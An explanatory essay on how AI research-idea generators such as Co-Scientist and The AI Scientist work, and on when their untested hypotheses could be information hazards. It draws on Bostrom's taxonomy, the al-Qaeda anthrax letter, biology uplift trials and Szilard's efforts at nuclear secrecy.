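# Dangerous hypotheses from AI idea generators

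## How AI systems generate research ideas

An AI idea generator is a system that proposes hypotheses or research plans, whether or not it can also carry them out. A hypothesis here means a proposed answer or research direction that nobody has yet tested or proved. Scientists now use idea generators to look for new uses of old medicines or to explain how bacteria evolve. Most of the proposals are harmless, and many turn out to be wrong. A few could help someone cause serious harm even before anyone tests them, because knowing what to try can be the hard part. Developers can filter out such hypotheses so that the system never produces or shows them, flag them to the user as possibly dangerous, or escalate them to someone else, such as a review body or a government.

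Discussions of dangerous AI-generated hypotheses use two terms from older debates about risky research. An information hazard, in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's phrase, is a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. For example, publishing working instructions for making a poison could help a reader poison someone. Dual use means the ability to serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Data on viruses can help people design vaccines, but it can also help people who want to cause disease. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) mentions access restrictions on sensitive datasets in virology and genomics, and dual use is one reason for them.

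### From idea to publication

Research moves from an idea to a plan, then to an experiment and finally to publication, and people know different things at each stage. For example, *When AI Starts Suggesting What Scientists Should Test Next* (Thakur, 2026) describes a project in which Google's Co-Scientist, an idea generator, proposed existing medicines and other compounds as possible treatments for acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. At that point the researchers had candidates and arguments for them, but did not know whether any of them worked.

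A plan adds a way to test the idea. In this case the researchers chose four leukaemia cell lines, representing different subtypes of the disease, and a non-cancerous line for comparison. Planning lets a team work out what a test will cost and which result would count against the idea, but it adds no support for the idea. The experiment supplied the first evidence, and it was mixed. One compound acted most strongly on one of the leukaemia lines and less strongly on two others. Nobody yet knew whether it would help a patient, since tests on cells cannot replace animal studies and clinical trials. Publication in *Nature* in May 2026 let people outside the team check the work. After publication, authors also lose control over who reads a result. With an idea generator, though, a clear written version of the claim exists from the start.

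### Google's AI co-scientist

*Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes how an early version of the AI co-scientist works. The user states a research goal in ordinary language. The goal can be a single sentence or a long document with hundreds of papers attached, and it can include practical limits, such as what the user's laboratory can do. The system turns the goal into preferences and criteria for judging its own output. By default, a hypothesis should fit the goal and be plausible, novel, testable and safe. The first round of review includes a preliminary safety assessment.

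A Supervisor program then distributes work among several agents, which all run on the same language model, Gemini 2.0, with different instructions. The Generation agent searches the web for papers, summarises them and writes a first batch of hypotheses. It also simulates debates between experts, who take turns criticising or refining an idea.

The Reflection agent acts as a peer reviewer. It first reviews hypotheses quickly, without looking anything up, and discards those with obvious flaws. It then searches the literature to review the rest. In a more thorough review, it breaks a hypothesis into assumptions and then into smaller ones, and assesses each separately. A faulty assumption doesn't invalidate the hypothesis if the central claim can hold without it.

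The hypotheses then enter a tournament, in which the Ranking agent compares them in pairs and gives them Elo ratings, the system used to rate chess players. Each new hypothesis starts at 1,200 points, gains points when it wins a comparison and loses points when it doesn't. In the usual chess formula, a player rated A has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)) against a player rated B, so a 200-point lead gives an expected score of about 76%. A win for a hypothesis, however, means only that the model judged its text better than the other hypothesis's text.

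The Evolution agent reworks the leading hypotheses by combining or simplifying them, filling gaps in their reasoning, or deliberately moving away from them to find something different. The reworked versions enter the tournament as new hypotheses and the originals stay in, so a bad revision does not displace a good idea. Another agent groups similar hypotheses, and a Meta-review agent summarises recurring criticisms. The system adds that summary to the agents' instructions for the next round, so the output can improve without retraining the model.

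At the end, the scientist receives an overview of the leading research directions, with the reasons for them and suggested experiments. The overview can also name specialists who might review the ideas. Scientists decide what to test, and they can also step in earlier by changing the goal, writing reviews or entering their own hypotheses in the tournament.

The best-known trial of Co-Scientist used a question that its user had already answered. The microbiologist José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out how a family of drug-resistant bacteria spreads resistance, and had not yet published the result. According to Google DeepMind, Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist in 2024 and within two days received five ranked explanations, with the team's own at the top. Having that idea at the start would have saved the team years, but Penadés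 could recognise it as correct only because they had already done the laboratory work. Another user could not have told from the text which of the five plausible explanations was true.

### A system that also runs experiments

*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and academic partners that takes an idea through to a finished paper. The user names a subfield of machine learning. The system builds up a collection of research directions, each with a title, a rationale and an experimental plan, then searches the literature and discards any that are too close to existing work. It then writes and runs the code, plots the results, drafts the manuscript and reviews it.

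The team submitted three of these manuscripts to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers came from AI, but not which ones. One of the three scored 6.33 on average, above the typical threshold for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as agreed in advance. The workshop's bar was fairly low, with about 70% of submissions accepted, and people had picked out the most promising material at each stage. The team judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference.

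A person sees the co-scientist's proposals before they are tested. The AI Scientist can test an idea before any person has read it, although its experiments run only on computers. Robin, which Thakur describes alongside the co-scientist, falls between the two. It proposes a hypothesis and an experiment, people do the laboratory work, and Robin then analyses the data and suggests what to try next.

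### Scoring ideas that nobody has tested

Finding out whether a new hypothesis about a living cell is right requires an experiment that nobody has done. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts this with mathematics and program search, where software can verify a candidate solution at negligible cost, often immediately. In biomedicine, each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

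Developers therefore score what a reader can judge from the page, such as whether an idea contradicts established findings and whether somebody has already published it. These scores are proxies for correctness, and they are imperfect even as measures of consistency and novelty. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 research systems and found that only 38% reported any method for checking novelty, which they treat as a rough figure. The goals can also conflict. According to Google DeepMind, agents tuned for caution can drift towards what is already known, while agents tuned for originality are more likely to go wrong.

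Gottweis and colleagues tested whether the co-scientist's tournament ratings tracked accuracy. They used GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions with known answers, and found that higher-rated answers tended to be right more often. The top-rated answer was correct 78.4% of the time. That is encouraging, but an exam question is much easier to score than an open research problem. On 11 open problems, the experts who had posed them ranked the co-scientist's output against that of three other models. Its average rank was 2.36, the best of the four, though random ordering would have given 2.5. Gottweis and colleagues caution that the tournament ratings may reward qualities that scientists do not value.

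### AI ideas and human ideas compared

Two experiments at Stanford University measured the difference between a promising proposal and a successful project. Both used a model from 2024, so they are outdated as a measure of what AI can do, but they still provide evidence of how well people judge untested ideas.

For the original experiment, reported in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 49 researchers in natural-language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. Each researcher wrote a proposal on one of seven topics, and an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote another on the same topic. The team used a language model to put all the proposals into one style, so that the writing would not reveal the source. Then 79 reviewers wrote 298 blind reviews.

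On a ten-point scale, the reviewers gave the AI ideas 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, a statistically significant difference. The AI ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility, 6.34 against 6.61, but that gap could easily be due to chance. The human ideas may not have been the writers' best. Of the 49 writers, 37 came up with their ideas on the spot, and on average the writers ranked them at about the top 43% of their own past ideas.

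Reviewers also disagreed a good deal. When the team split them into halves and compared the ideas each half ranked best and worst, the halves agreed 56.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The best AI judge agreed with the human scores 53.3% of the time. Generating many ideas was also less useful than it looked, because only about 200 of the agent's 4,000 ideas per topic were distinct.

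In a follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out 24 AI ideas and 19 human ones. The researchers could change experimental details but not the core method. They spent 103 hours on average, and each wrote a short paper. Fifty-eight reviewers then scored the finished projects without knowing which ideas came from AI.

| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
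|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

After execution, scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure. The AI ideas' final scores were also lower, but when each idea's scores were averaged into one, the difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not establish that the human ideas were better. In most cases, an idea's score on paper correlated only weakly with its score after execution. For the AI ideas, reviewers' early excitement had a moderately negative correlation with their later excitement. If specialists struggle to tell from a proposal whether a harmless method will work, there is little reason to expect them to do better with a harmful one.

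### Late 2026: more ideas than tests

Idea generators have improved a great deal since those experiments, most clearly in mathematics. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI has now solved open problems, and that by September 2026 companies were using new proofs to show off their models' scientific ability. In February 2026 mathematicians set a challenge of ten unpublished research problems. Aletheia, a Google DeepMind system that pairs a proof generator with a checker, solved six of them within the allotted week. When a system writes its proof in a formal language such as Lean, a computer can verify every step. An idea can then be confirmed almost as soon as it is generated, with no laboratory stage in which somebody might pause to consider the consequences.

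AI systems have also made progress in the experimental sciences, though more slowly. In the liver disease research that Google DeepMind describes, Gary Peltz of Stanford picked two candidate drugs and Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on human liver cells, two of Co-Scientist's drugs showed a benefit and neither of Peltz's did. Five drugs are far too few for a general comparison, and a benefit in cells does not establish that a drug will work in patients. According to Zitnik, laboratories across the field have confirmed several findings from AI systems, but evidence for the full cycle from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis is still often anecdotal.

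Asking AI for ideas has become an ordinary part of research. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists using ChatGPT. Scientists exploring new directions often asked the model to propose what to investigate. Those working on a specific question more often brought their own idea and asked for help refining or evaluating it.

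As a result, many scientists have a queue of ideas to test. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, combined a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain with data on how people use Google's Gemini. Nearly half of the scientists used AI every day. Those who said they saved time overall estimated the saving at just under seven hours a week on average, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026). Hall reports that 46% of those who save time spend more than a quarter of the saving on verifying AI output. About 44% of all respondents said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection.

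About 41% of the scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and roughly 25% said it had shrunk. The scientists were recruited through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users, and the survey could not determine how much of the growth AI caused. It also did not assess what was in the backlogs. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Codreanu said that many of the hypotheses seemed worth considering, but that the team had not looked specifically at their quality.

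Researchers usually treat a backlog of untested AI-generated hypotheses as a capacity problem, to be solved with more laboratories, more automation and better ways of choosing what to test. People read, sort and share these hypotheses long before testing them, so one that is dangerous to read could cause harm while still untested.

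## How an untested idea can do harm

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, catalogued the ways true information can cause harm. The examples range from a football score heard before watching the match to the physics behind nuclear weapons. Bostrom did not estimate how common such harms are or weigh them against the benefits of knowledge, and thought the best response is often to do nothing. The paper groups hazards by the damage they do and by how information passes between people. The second grouping matters more for AI-generated hypotheses because it separates a bare idea from the details needed to carry it out.

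### Kinds of information hazard

A data hazard comes from specific data, such as a blueprint or a genetic sequence. One of Bostrom's examples is the genome of the virus that caused the 1918 influenza pandemic, which was already public when his paper appeared. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, such as making a bomb from nuclear fission, because a capable reader can work out the details. Even showing that something can be done may be enough to create a hazard, because rivals then know that it is worth trying.

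An attention hazard comes from pointing to something that people already know or could find out. Someone who wants to do harm must search among countless possible methods, and a warning about the most effective ones shortens the search. Trying to suppress an idea can also draw attention to it. *Spycatcher*, which Bostrom calls a rather dull book, became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

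A template hazard arises when people copy an example. A firm may imitate a rival's organisation, and people pick up habits from those around them. A wave of suicides among young men followed the publication of Goethe's *The Sorrows of Young Werther* in 1774, and later studies linked media reports of prominent suicides to further ones. A signalling hazard arises from what an action reveals about the person who takes it. Serious academics may avoid a subject that attracts cranks because working on it could damage their reputations, leaving an important field unstudied. Bostrom also lists evocation hazard, in which a vivid presentation does harm that a dry account of the same facts would not.

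A dangerous hypothesis from an idea generator is mainly an idea hazard if nobody has thought of it before, because the idea itself is the risk. If it is already in the literature, it is mainly an attention hazard, because the risk comes from the system having picked it out. A ranked list like the co-scientist's would shorten an attacker's search even if every harmful idea on it had been published decades ago.

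### The al-Qaeda letter

The best-known evidence for attention hazard is a message that Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, wrote on 15 April 1999 to Muhammad Atef, the head of al-Qaeda's military committee. A journalist found it on a computer bought in Kabul. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qaida's Anthrax Program* reproduces part of the text. Al-Zawahiri had been reading a book about biological weapons and wrote that al-Qaeda had overlooked them until "the enemy drew our attention to them" with frequent warnings about how easy they were to make. Al-Zawahiri and Atef started a small programme the following month.

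The warnings may have included a television appearance by William Cohen, the US defence secretary, in November 1997. He held up a bag of sugar to show how little anthrax it would take to kill half the population of Washington. Such warnings contained no secret information, and al-Zawahiri's reading list consisted of published books and articles.

The letter suggests that public warnings helped steer al-Qaeda's existing ambition to acquire weapons of mass destruction towards one kind of weapon, but it does not show that they created the ambition. Harmouch (2026) describes the ambition as longstanding, and Bin Laden had called acquiring such weapons a religious duty in 1998. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, dated the group's interest to 1995, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway. Al-Qaeda's programme never produced a usable weapon.

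### Hypothesis, experiment, result and recipe

A hypothesis can be dangerous in a different way from the experiment that tests it, the experiment's result, or a set of instructions. For example, an idea generator might propose that a common type of door lock has a particular weakness.

| What exists | How it could do harm | What a burglar would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis: the lock may have this weakness | A burglar tries something they would not have thought of | Confidence that it works, a tool and a method |
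| Experiment: someone tries it on a real lock | The test itself causes damage or injury | News of the outcome |
| Result: the lock opens | A burglar knows that the effort will pay off | A tool and a reliable method |
| Recipe: drawings and instructions | Less capable burglars can do it too | Materials, practice and an opportunity |

Laboratory safety rules exist to prevent physical accidents, which can hurt people even if nobody outside the building has heard of the idea being tested. The rules don't prevent harm from a hypothesis that somebody reads on a screen. An idea can also be dangerous even if testing it is safe, as with a calculation on an isolated computer.

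These stages can overlap when AI does the work. The experiments Co-Scientist suggests may already include part of a method, and The AI Scientist can produce a result before anyone has read the idea.

### Harm from ideas that may be false

Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers only true information. He sets aside harm from falsehoods because much of it is obvious. An untested hypothesis may well be false, so on a strict reading nobody could call it an information hazard until someone had tested it, and by then a warning might be too late.

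One solution is to treat a hazard as a risk judged in advance. Convergence Analysis' *What are information hazards?* argues that a paper about a plausibly dangerous technology can create an information hazard even if the technology later proves safe. Similarly, a driver risks crashing even on a journey that ends safely. On this view, a hypothesis with a one-in-twenty chance of being correct has a one-in-twenty chance of being the kind of information Bostrom had in mind.

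Bostrom's paper also gives the example of a man called Bob, who believes everything in a certain scripture and follows all its instructions. Bob has not yet noticed that it contains an instruction to drink sea water. The instruction is bad, but it is true that the scripture contains it, and learning that truth could harm Bob. Likewise, "a leading AI system ranked this idea first" can be a true statement about a false idea, and someone who trusts the system too much may act on the idea.

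Whether an idea is true still matters, because some harms occur only if it is true, while others require only that people believe it. Suppose an AI hypothesizes that a particular model of lock has a weakness. If it doesn't, a burglar who relies on the hypothesis wastes time, but owners who believe it may still spend money replacing thousands of sound locks.

False ideas can spread widely with little support. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) recounts the case of "Bixonimania", an apparently invented disease that first appeared in preprints under the name of a nonexistent researcher. ChatGPT, Gemini and other AI systems repeated it as fact, and so did human researchers who relied on AI output. The case does not show that this claim did serious damage.

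False beliefs about an enemy can do far more harm. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, because they feared that Germany would get one first. Bostrom calls the fear reasonable at the time, but it turned out to be unfounded. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax and jihadist slogans to targets in the United States. According to CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism, the letters seemed to show that terrorists were now using weapons of mass destruction there. The FBI eventually concluded that an American government scientist had sent them, acting alone.

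How people should handle a worrying hypothesis depends on whether the danger comes from people believing it or from its being correct. Belief can cause panic or an arms race, but a test that refutes the idea can end that danger if the result is announced publicly. When the danger is that the idea is correct, testing can make matters worse, since a success turns a guess into a result that an attacker can rely on. A hypothesis can carry both dangers, and nobody knows beforehand what the test will show.

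### Why more information cannot hurt an ideal decision-maker acting alone

The idea that information can do harm seems to conflict with a basic result in decision theory. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an ideally rational person should never expect to lose by looking at free evidence before choosing. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces earlier versions of the argument to a 1931 paper by Hosiasson and an unpublished note by the philosopher Frank Ramsey.

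Suppose a doctor must choose between two treatments, A and B, and knows that exactly one of them will work. The chance that it is A is 60%, so without further evidence the doctor chooses A and succeeds 60% of the time. If a free test identifies the right treatment 80% of the time, whichever it is, a doctor who follows the test succeeds 80% of the time. The test harms some patients, because in 12% of cases A would have worked but the test points to B. But in 32% of cases the test correctly points to B when the doctor would have chosen A, so the success rate rises by 20 percentage points.

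The general proof works in the same way. Write p(s) for the probability that the world is in state s, u(a, s) for the value of taking act a in that state, and p(e) for the probability that the evidence comes out as e. Someone who chooses without looking can expect at best:

max over a of Σₛ p(s) u(a, s)

Someone who looks first can pick a different act for each outcome, and can expect:

Σₑ p(e) × [max over a of Σₛ p(s | e) u(a, s)]

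The second quantity is never smaller, because a person who looks can still do what they would have done without looking. It is larger whenever some outcome would give them a good reason to change their mind.

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists three conditions on which the guarantee depends: the person's starting probabilities are well behaved, the person sticks to a consistent plan as evidence comes in, and the choice of act does not alter the probabilities of the states. Real people often fall short of this ideal, even when no one else is involved. In one of Bostrom's examples, a recovering alcoholic may be better off not reading a vivid description of a fine wine, because reading it weakens their resolve.

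A deeper problem is that other people respond to what someone knows. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) illustrates this with two competing firms. For example, suppose the firms make the same product at no cost, and the price equals 12 minus their combined output. If both choose their output at the same time, each makes 4 units, the price is 4 and each earns 16.

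If the second firm can see the first firm's output before choosing its own, and the first firm knows this, the first firm makes 6 units. The second firm's best reply is 3, which brings the price down to 3. The first firm earns 18 and the second earns 9. The second firm has lost almost half its profit, even though what it learned was true and useful. It would do better if it could promise to ignore what it sees, but the first firm has no reason to believe such a promise. Bertschinger and colleagues proved that in almost any game, some small change to the set-up would give a player less information and a better expected outcome, unless one restricts which changes are allowed.

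Dangerous hypotheses usually do harm more simply, by reaching someone who uses them against others. A homeowner who privately learns that a lock is weak can replace it and is better off, as Good's theorem implies. But if the homeowner publishes the weakness, that changes what burglars do. The chance of a burglary then depends on the homeowner's decision to publish, so the theorem no longer applies. Asking whether the lock is weak can have the same effect if someone else can read the answer, for example in an AI system's stored records.

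### From a possible harm to a real hazard

To show that a particular hypothesis is dangerous enough to justify holding it back, someone would need to defend five premises:

1. The hypothesis is plausible enough to act on.
2. It is not already obvious to the people who would misuse it.
3. Finding it was a real obstacle for them.
4. Someone exists who is both able and willing to use it.
5. Defenders would gain less from it than attackers.

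Many AI-generated ideas fail, which supports people who doubt that such ideas are plausible enough to act on. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) cites a project in which only 21 of about 5,000 distinct AI-generated ideas led to genuine innovations. Asking another AI system to pick out the good ones does not help much. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 25,139 usable sets of ratings from scientists, who assessed hypotheses that 26 language models had generated from the research puzzles in the scientists' own papers. Language models acting as judges rated almost all the hypotheses as fairly good, while the experts marked weak ones harshly. The correlation between a model's ratings and the experts' never exceeded 0.35, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

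An attacker who follows such advice will mostly waste time. How much this protects us depends on how long each test takes. An attacker cannot work through 240 ideas if each one needs months in a laboratory, but needs only an afternoon if a computer can check each one in a minute. Attackers may also act on ideas that a careful scientist would reject, though those attempts are less likely to succeed.

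The scientists were also more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own work, which they rated as more feasible and more likely to be true, but less novel. If attackers choose the same way, they will tend to pass over surprising ideas and act on those closest to what they already had in mind. Non-reasoning models, which answer without working through a problem first, tended to produce hypotheses similar to one another's, so an attacker could get much the same list from any of them. Reasoning models produced a wider range, about as varied as the scientists' own ideas.

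Ideas that are obvious to specialists, however, may not be obvious to people who would do harm. Governments had worked on biological weapons for decades, yet al-Zawahiri claimed that al-Qaeda had overlooked them until others warned about them. How academic scientists choose their next project is also an imperfect guide to how a hostile group chooses a weapon. Still, the survey does show that people will not necessarily use the most original hypotheses.

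### Are skill and materials the real obstacle?

The most serious objection to the whole argument is that a lack of ideas rarely stops people from causing mass harm. Attackers also need materials, money and tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people gain through practice and find hard to put into words. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* argues that many assessments of AI and biological weapons give too much weight to explicit knowledge and too little to tacit knowledge or the difficulty of making the stages of a weapons programme work together. On this view, governments should focus on keeping hostile groups from acquiring expertise and combining it.

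The history of al-Qaeda's programme supports the objection. Al-Zawahiri concluded in his letter that the fastest, safest and cheapest course was to find a specialist. The first scientist the group recruited could not obtain what it needed, and al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. A successor was still at work when the American-led invasion forced al-Qaeda to abandon its laboratory in 2001. Aum Shinrikyo had far more money and better equipment, but its 1993 attempt to use anthrax also failed. Both groups knew what they wanted to make. There is some evidence against the objection, as an American government commission concluded in 2005 that al-Qaeda's programme had got further than intelligence agencies first believed.

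A large trial has since tested whether AI removes the obstacle. According to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), by early 2025 an OpenAI model was outperforming 94% of expert virologists on written troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Nobody knew whether that would help a beginner in a laboratory. The research organisation Active Site recruited 153 novices and randomly gave some access to language models, while the rest had only the internet. Over eight weeks, they attempted tasks modelled on laboratory work with viruses.

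*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that 5.2% of the AI group (about four people) and 6.6% of the internet group (about five) completed the core tasks. With so few completions, the trial could easily have missed a modest effect in either direction. But the AI group needed less time and fewer attempts to grow cells. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle equipment or what healthy cells look like.

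For biology tasks done on a computer, however, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with language models did better than novices with only the internet, and in some cases better than experts. AI may also help people put tacit skill into words. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) describes an experiment in which novice tutors received written guidance that models had drawn from experts' practice. But tutoring involves no laboratory work, and a written explanation of how to hold a pipette is a poor substitute for hands-on practice.

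The Active Site trial also provides little evidence about dangerous hypotheses, because everyone in it received the same tasks. It measured help with carrying out a known plan, not the value of learning what to try. A new idea matters most to people who already have the skill and equipment to use it, and they were not in the trial. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that help for experts matters more than help for novices and is likely to come first. The skill-and-materials objection is therefore strong against the fear that a chatbot could enable a beginner to make a bioweapon. It is weaker against the fear that a trained specialist could get a missing idea from an AI, and weaker still in mathematics and software, where an attack may need no physical materials.

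### Who would use the idea, and who would benefit

The people with the skill to use a dangerous idea are mostly scientists, engineers and government employees who don't want to, while the groups that want to cause mass harm usually lack the skill. The standard counterexample is the 2001 anthrax letters. According to CTC Sentinel, the FBI held Bruce Ivins, a biological weapons researcher with access to highly secure laboratories, solely responsible. Ivins died before any trial, so no court tested that finding. If it is correct, one person was both able and willing. But Ivins worked with anthrax professionally and needed no new idea, so the case does not show that a hypothesis would have made the difference.

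States are more likely users of an idea that is hard to carry out, since they can assemble the teams and equipment it requires. But a government that used a biological weapon, or gave one to a terrorist group, would risk massive retaliation if others traced the weapon back to it. Espionage and attacks on computer systems carry much less risk of retaliation, so capable users are more likely to act on ideas in those fields.

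Convergence Analysis points out that hazardous information can still be worth sharing, because a hazard is a risk of some harm, which the benefits may outweigh. The possibility of misuse is therefore not enough to justify withholding a hypothesis. Defenders can often use an idea that attackers could use, and they cannot prepare for a weakness they do not know about. Bostrom cites the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that openness, at least in peacetime, makes a country stronger even in purely military terms. Kantrowitz also warned that people with access to secrets gain status and power from it, so they have a reason to exaggerate the danger of publication.

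Whether an untested idea helps defenders or attackers more depends largely on how quickly each side can act. A company that can fix its software overnight may gain a great deal from hearing about a possible weakness. If the possible weakness is in a million door locks, the owners cannot replace them all in a week, and a burglar can try it on any that remain.

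## Keeping a conjecture secret: the nuclear cases

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany for England, tried to keep the idea of a nuclear chain reaction secret years before anyone knew whether it could work. According to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US government profile, the idea came to him in September 1933. If an atom released more than one neutron for each one it absorbed, those neutrons could trigger the same reaction in other atoms. Szilard knew of no element that behaved this way, but in one that did, the reaction would sustain itself and might power a bomb.

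Szilard applied for a British patent in 1934. Weart explains in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) that a patent was the only means a scientist then had of controlling how others used his work. The reactions Szilard described could not have worked, and the patent contained no design for a bomb. He offered the patent to the government to keep it out of print. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, the War Office turned it down in October 1935, but the Admiralty accepted it in February 1936.

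In 1935 Szilard also proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists were cool towards him because they thought his chain reaction would not work, suspected he wanted the patent for money, and found scientific secrecy alien. Szilard had expected this, writing that action would seem "premature to take" until it was too late.

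His critics were right about the mechanism. By December 1938 Szilard had given up, and he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. That same month, chemists in Berlin discovered that uranium atoms split when neutrons strike them, a process now called fission. Szilard heard the news in January and telegraphed to reinstate the patent. Its text had not changed, but other people had discovered the mechanism it lacked. A hypothesis that looks harmless can therefore become dangerous later, even if its author does no more work on it.

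### The failed agreement of 1939

Szilard was by then in New York, where he asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on fission private. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard recalls in *The Intellectual Migration* that Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility and put the chance at 10%. Their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if the result could kill you. Both Fermi and Szilard thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down an unlikely possibility and Szilard by assuming the reaction would work and taking precautions.

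On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a rival group in Paris. He explained the danger and said he would cable if scientists in New York agreed on any steps. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot-Curie, but said nothing about secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, and in March the French team published its finding that uranium releases neutrons when it splits.

Two groups at Columbia had independently found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another Hungarian physicist, Edward Teller, then pressed Fermi to delay publication. Fermi considered publication basic to scientific morality, but accepted the majority's view. He changed his mind when he heard about the French paper, because he thought there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard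 disagreed, because nobody had yet published how many neutrons each split released, which would help determine whether a chain reaction was possible.

At the end of March, Szilard and his allies proposed a way to keep such results private without denying anyone credit. Scientists would still send papers to journals, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two leading British physicists promised support, and a group in Washington agreed to withhold its future results. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr doubted that fission could cause a devastating explosion, or that anyone could hide important results from military experts, but he went along with the plan.

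Joliot-Curie refused. "Question studied my opinion is to publish now," he cabled in April. According to Weart, he believed in the international fellowship of scientists, and his team expected nuclear power long before a nuclear weapon. If others published first, the French might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They also doubted that every laboratory would honour a pact promoted, as far as they knew, by two refugees on the margins of Columbia. A letter from Fermi or Bohr might have been more persuasive. Even if everyone honoured the pact, copies of the papers would probably reach Germany and the Soviet Union.

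An American news service had mistakenly reported that the Washington group had already announced the French team's discovery. The group had seen a different, harmless effect, but the French took the report as a sign that the secret was out.

George Pegram, the head of Columbia's physics department, then decided to publish everything. According to Szilard, this decision too rested on a misunderstanding. Szilard had told Maurice Goldhaber, a physicist in Illinois, about the Columbia results, and Goldhaber had promised to keep them secret. Rabi learned that Goldhaber knew about the results and concluded that they had already spread.

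On 22 April the French team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, so the estimate made a chain reaction look easier than it was. Despite the error, it convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries started official research programmes.

Weart calls the failure of Szilard's plan disastrous, but the plan could never have hidden fission itself, which scientists in Berlin had discovered and published. According to *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a study of 1939 reactions to the discovery, it was common knowledge that a bomb of awesome power had come closer to reality. At best, Szilard and his allies could have delayed a measurement that a few other laboratories were able to make.

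### Voluntary censorship in 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but their American colleagues kept publishing. The US government would not intervene. At a meeting in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the physicists might impose whatever censorship they felt necessary.

Szilard had already withheld his own paper on how to build a nuclear reactor. He also used it to pressure the government, proposing to publish unless officials asked him not to and did something about the research. Albert Einstein described the paper in a letter that an intermediary forwarded to President Roosevelt, and another official meeting followed.

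Fermi and Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, had meanwhile measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons, which would determine whether it could be used in a reactor. It absorbed very few. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested keeping the figure private, but he complied when Pegram later asked him to withhold it.

In May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would create a new element, later named plutonium, which might undergo fission. Turner had not realised that he was describing the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard persuaded him to delay publication. In June, however, two physicists at Berkeley, who had not seen the connection with fission, published an experiment on the first step of the same process. Voluntary censorship failed here because it depended on authors recognising when their own work was dangerous.

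Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, set up a more formal system through a new committee of the National Research Council. Journal editors agreed to send his committee any paper on fission before printing it. Members circulated the papers by post, cleared the harmless ones, and let only a limited number of researchers see the rest. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Szilard had earlier asked for a fund to compensate young physicists, whose careers would otherwise suffer from the secrecy.

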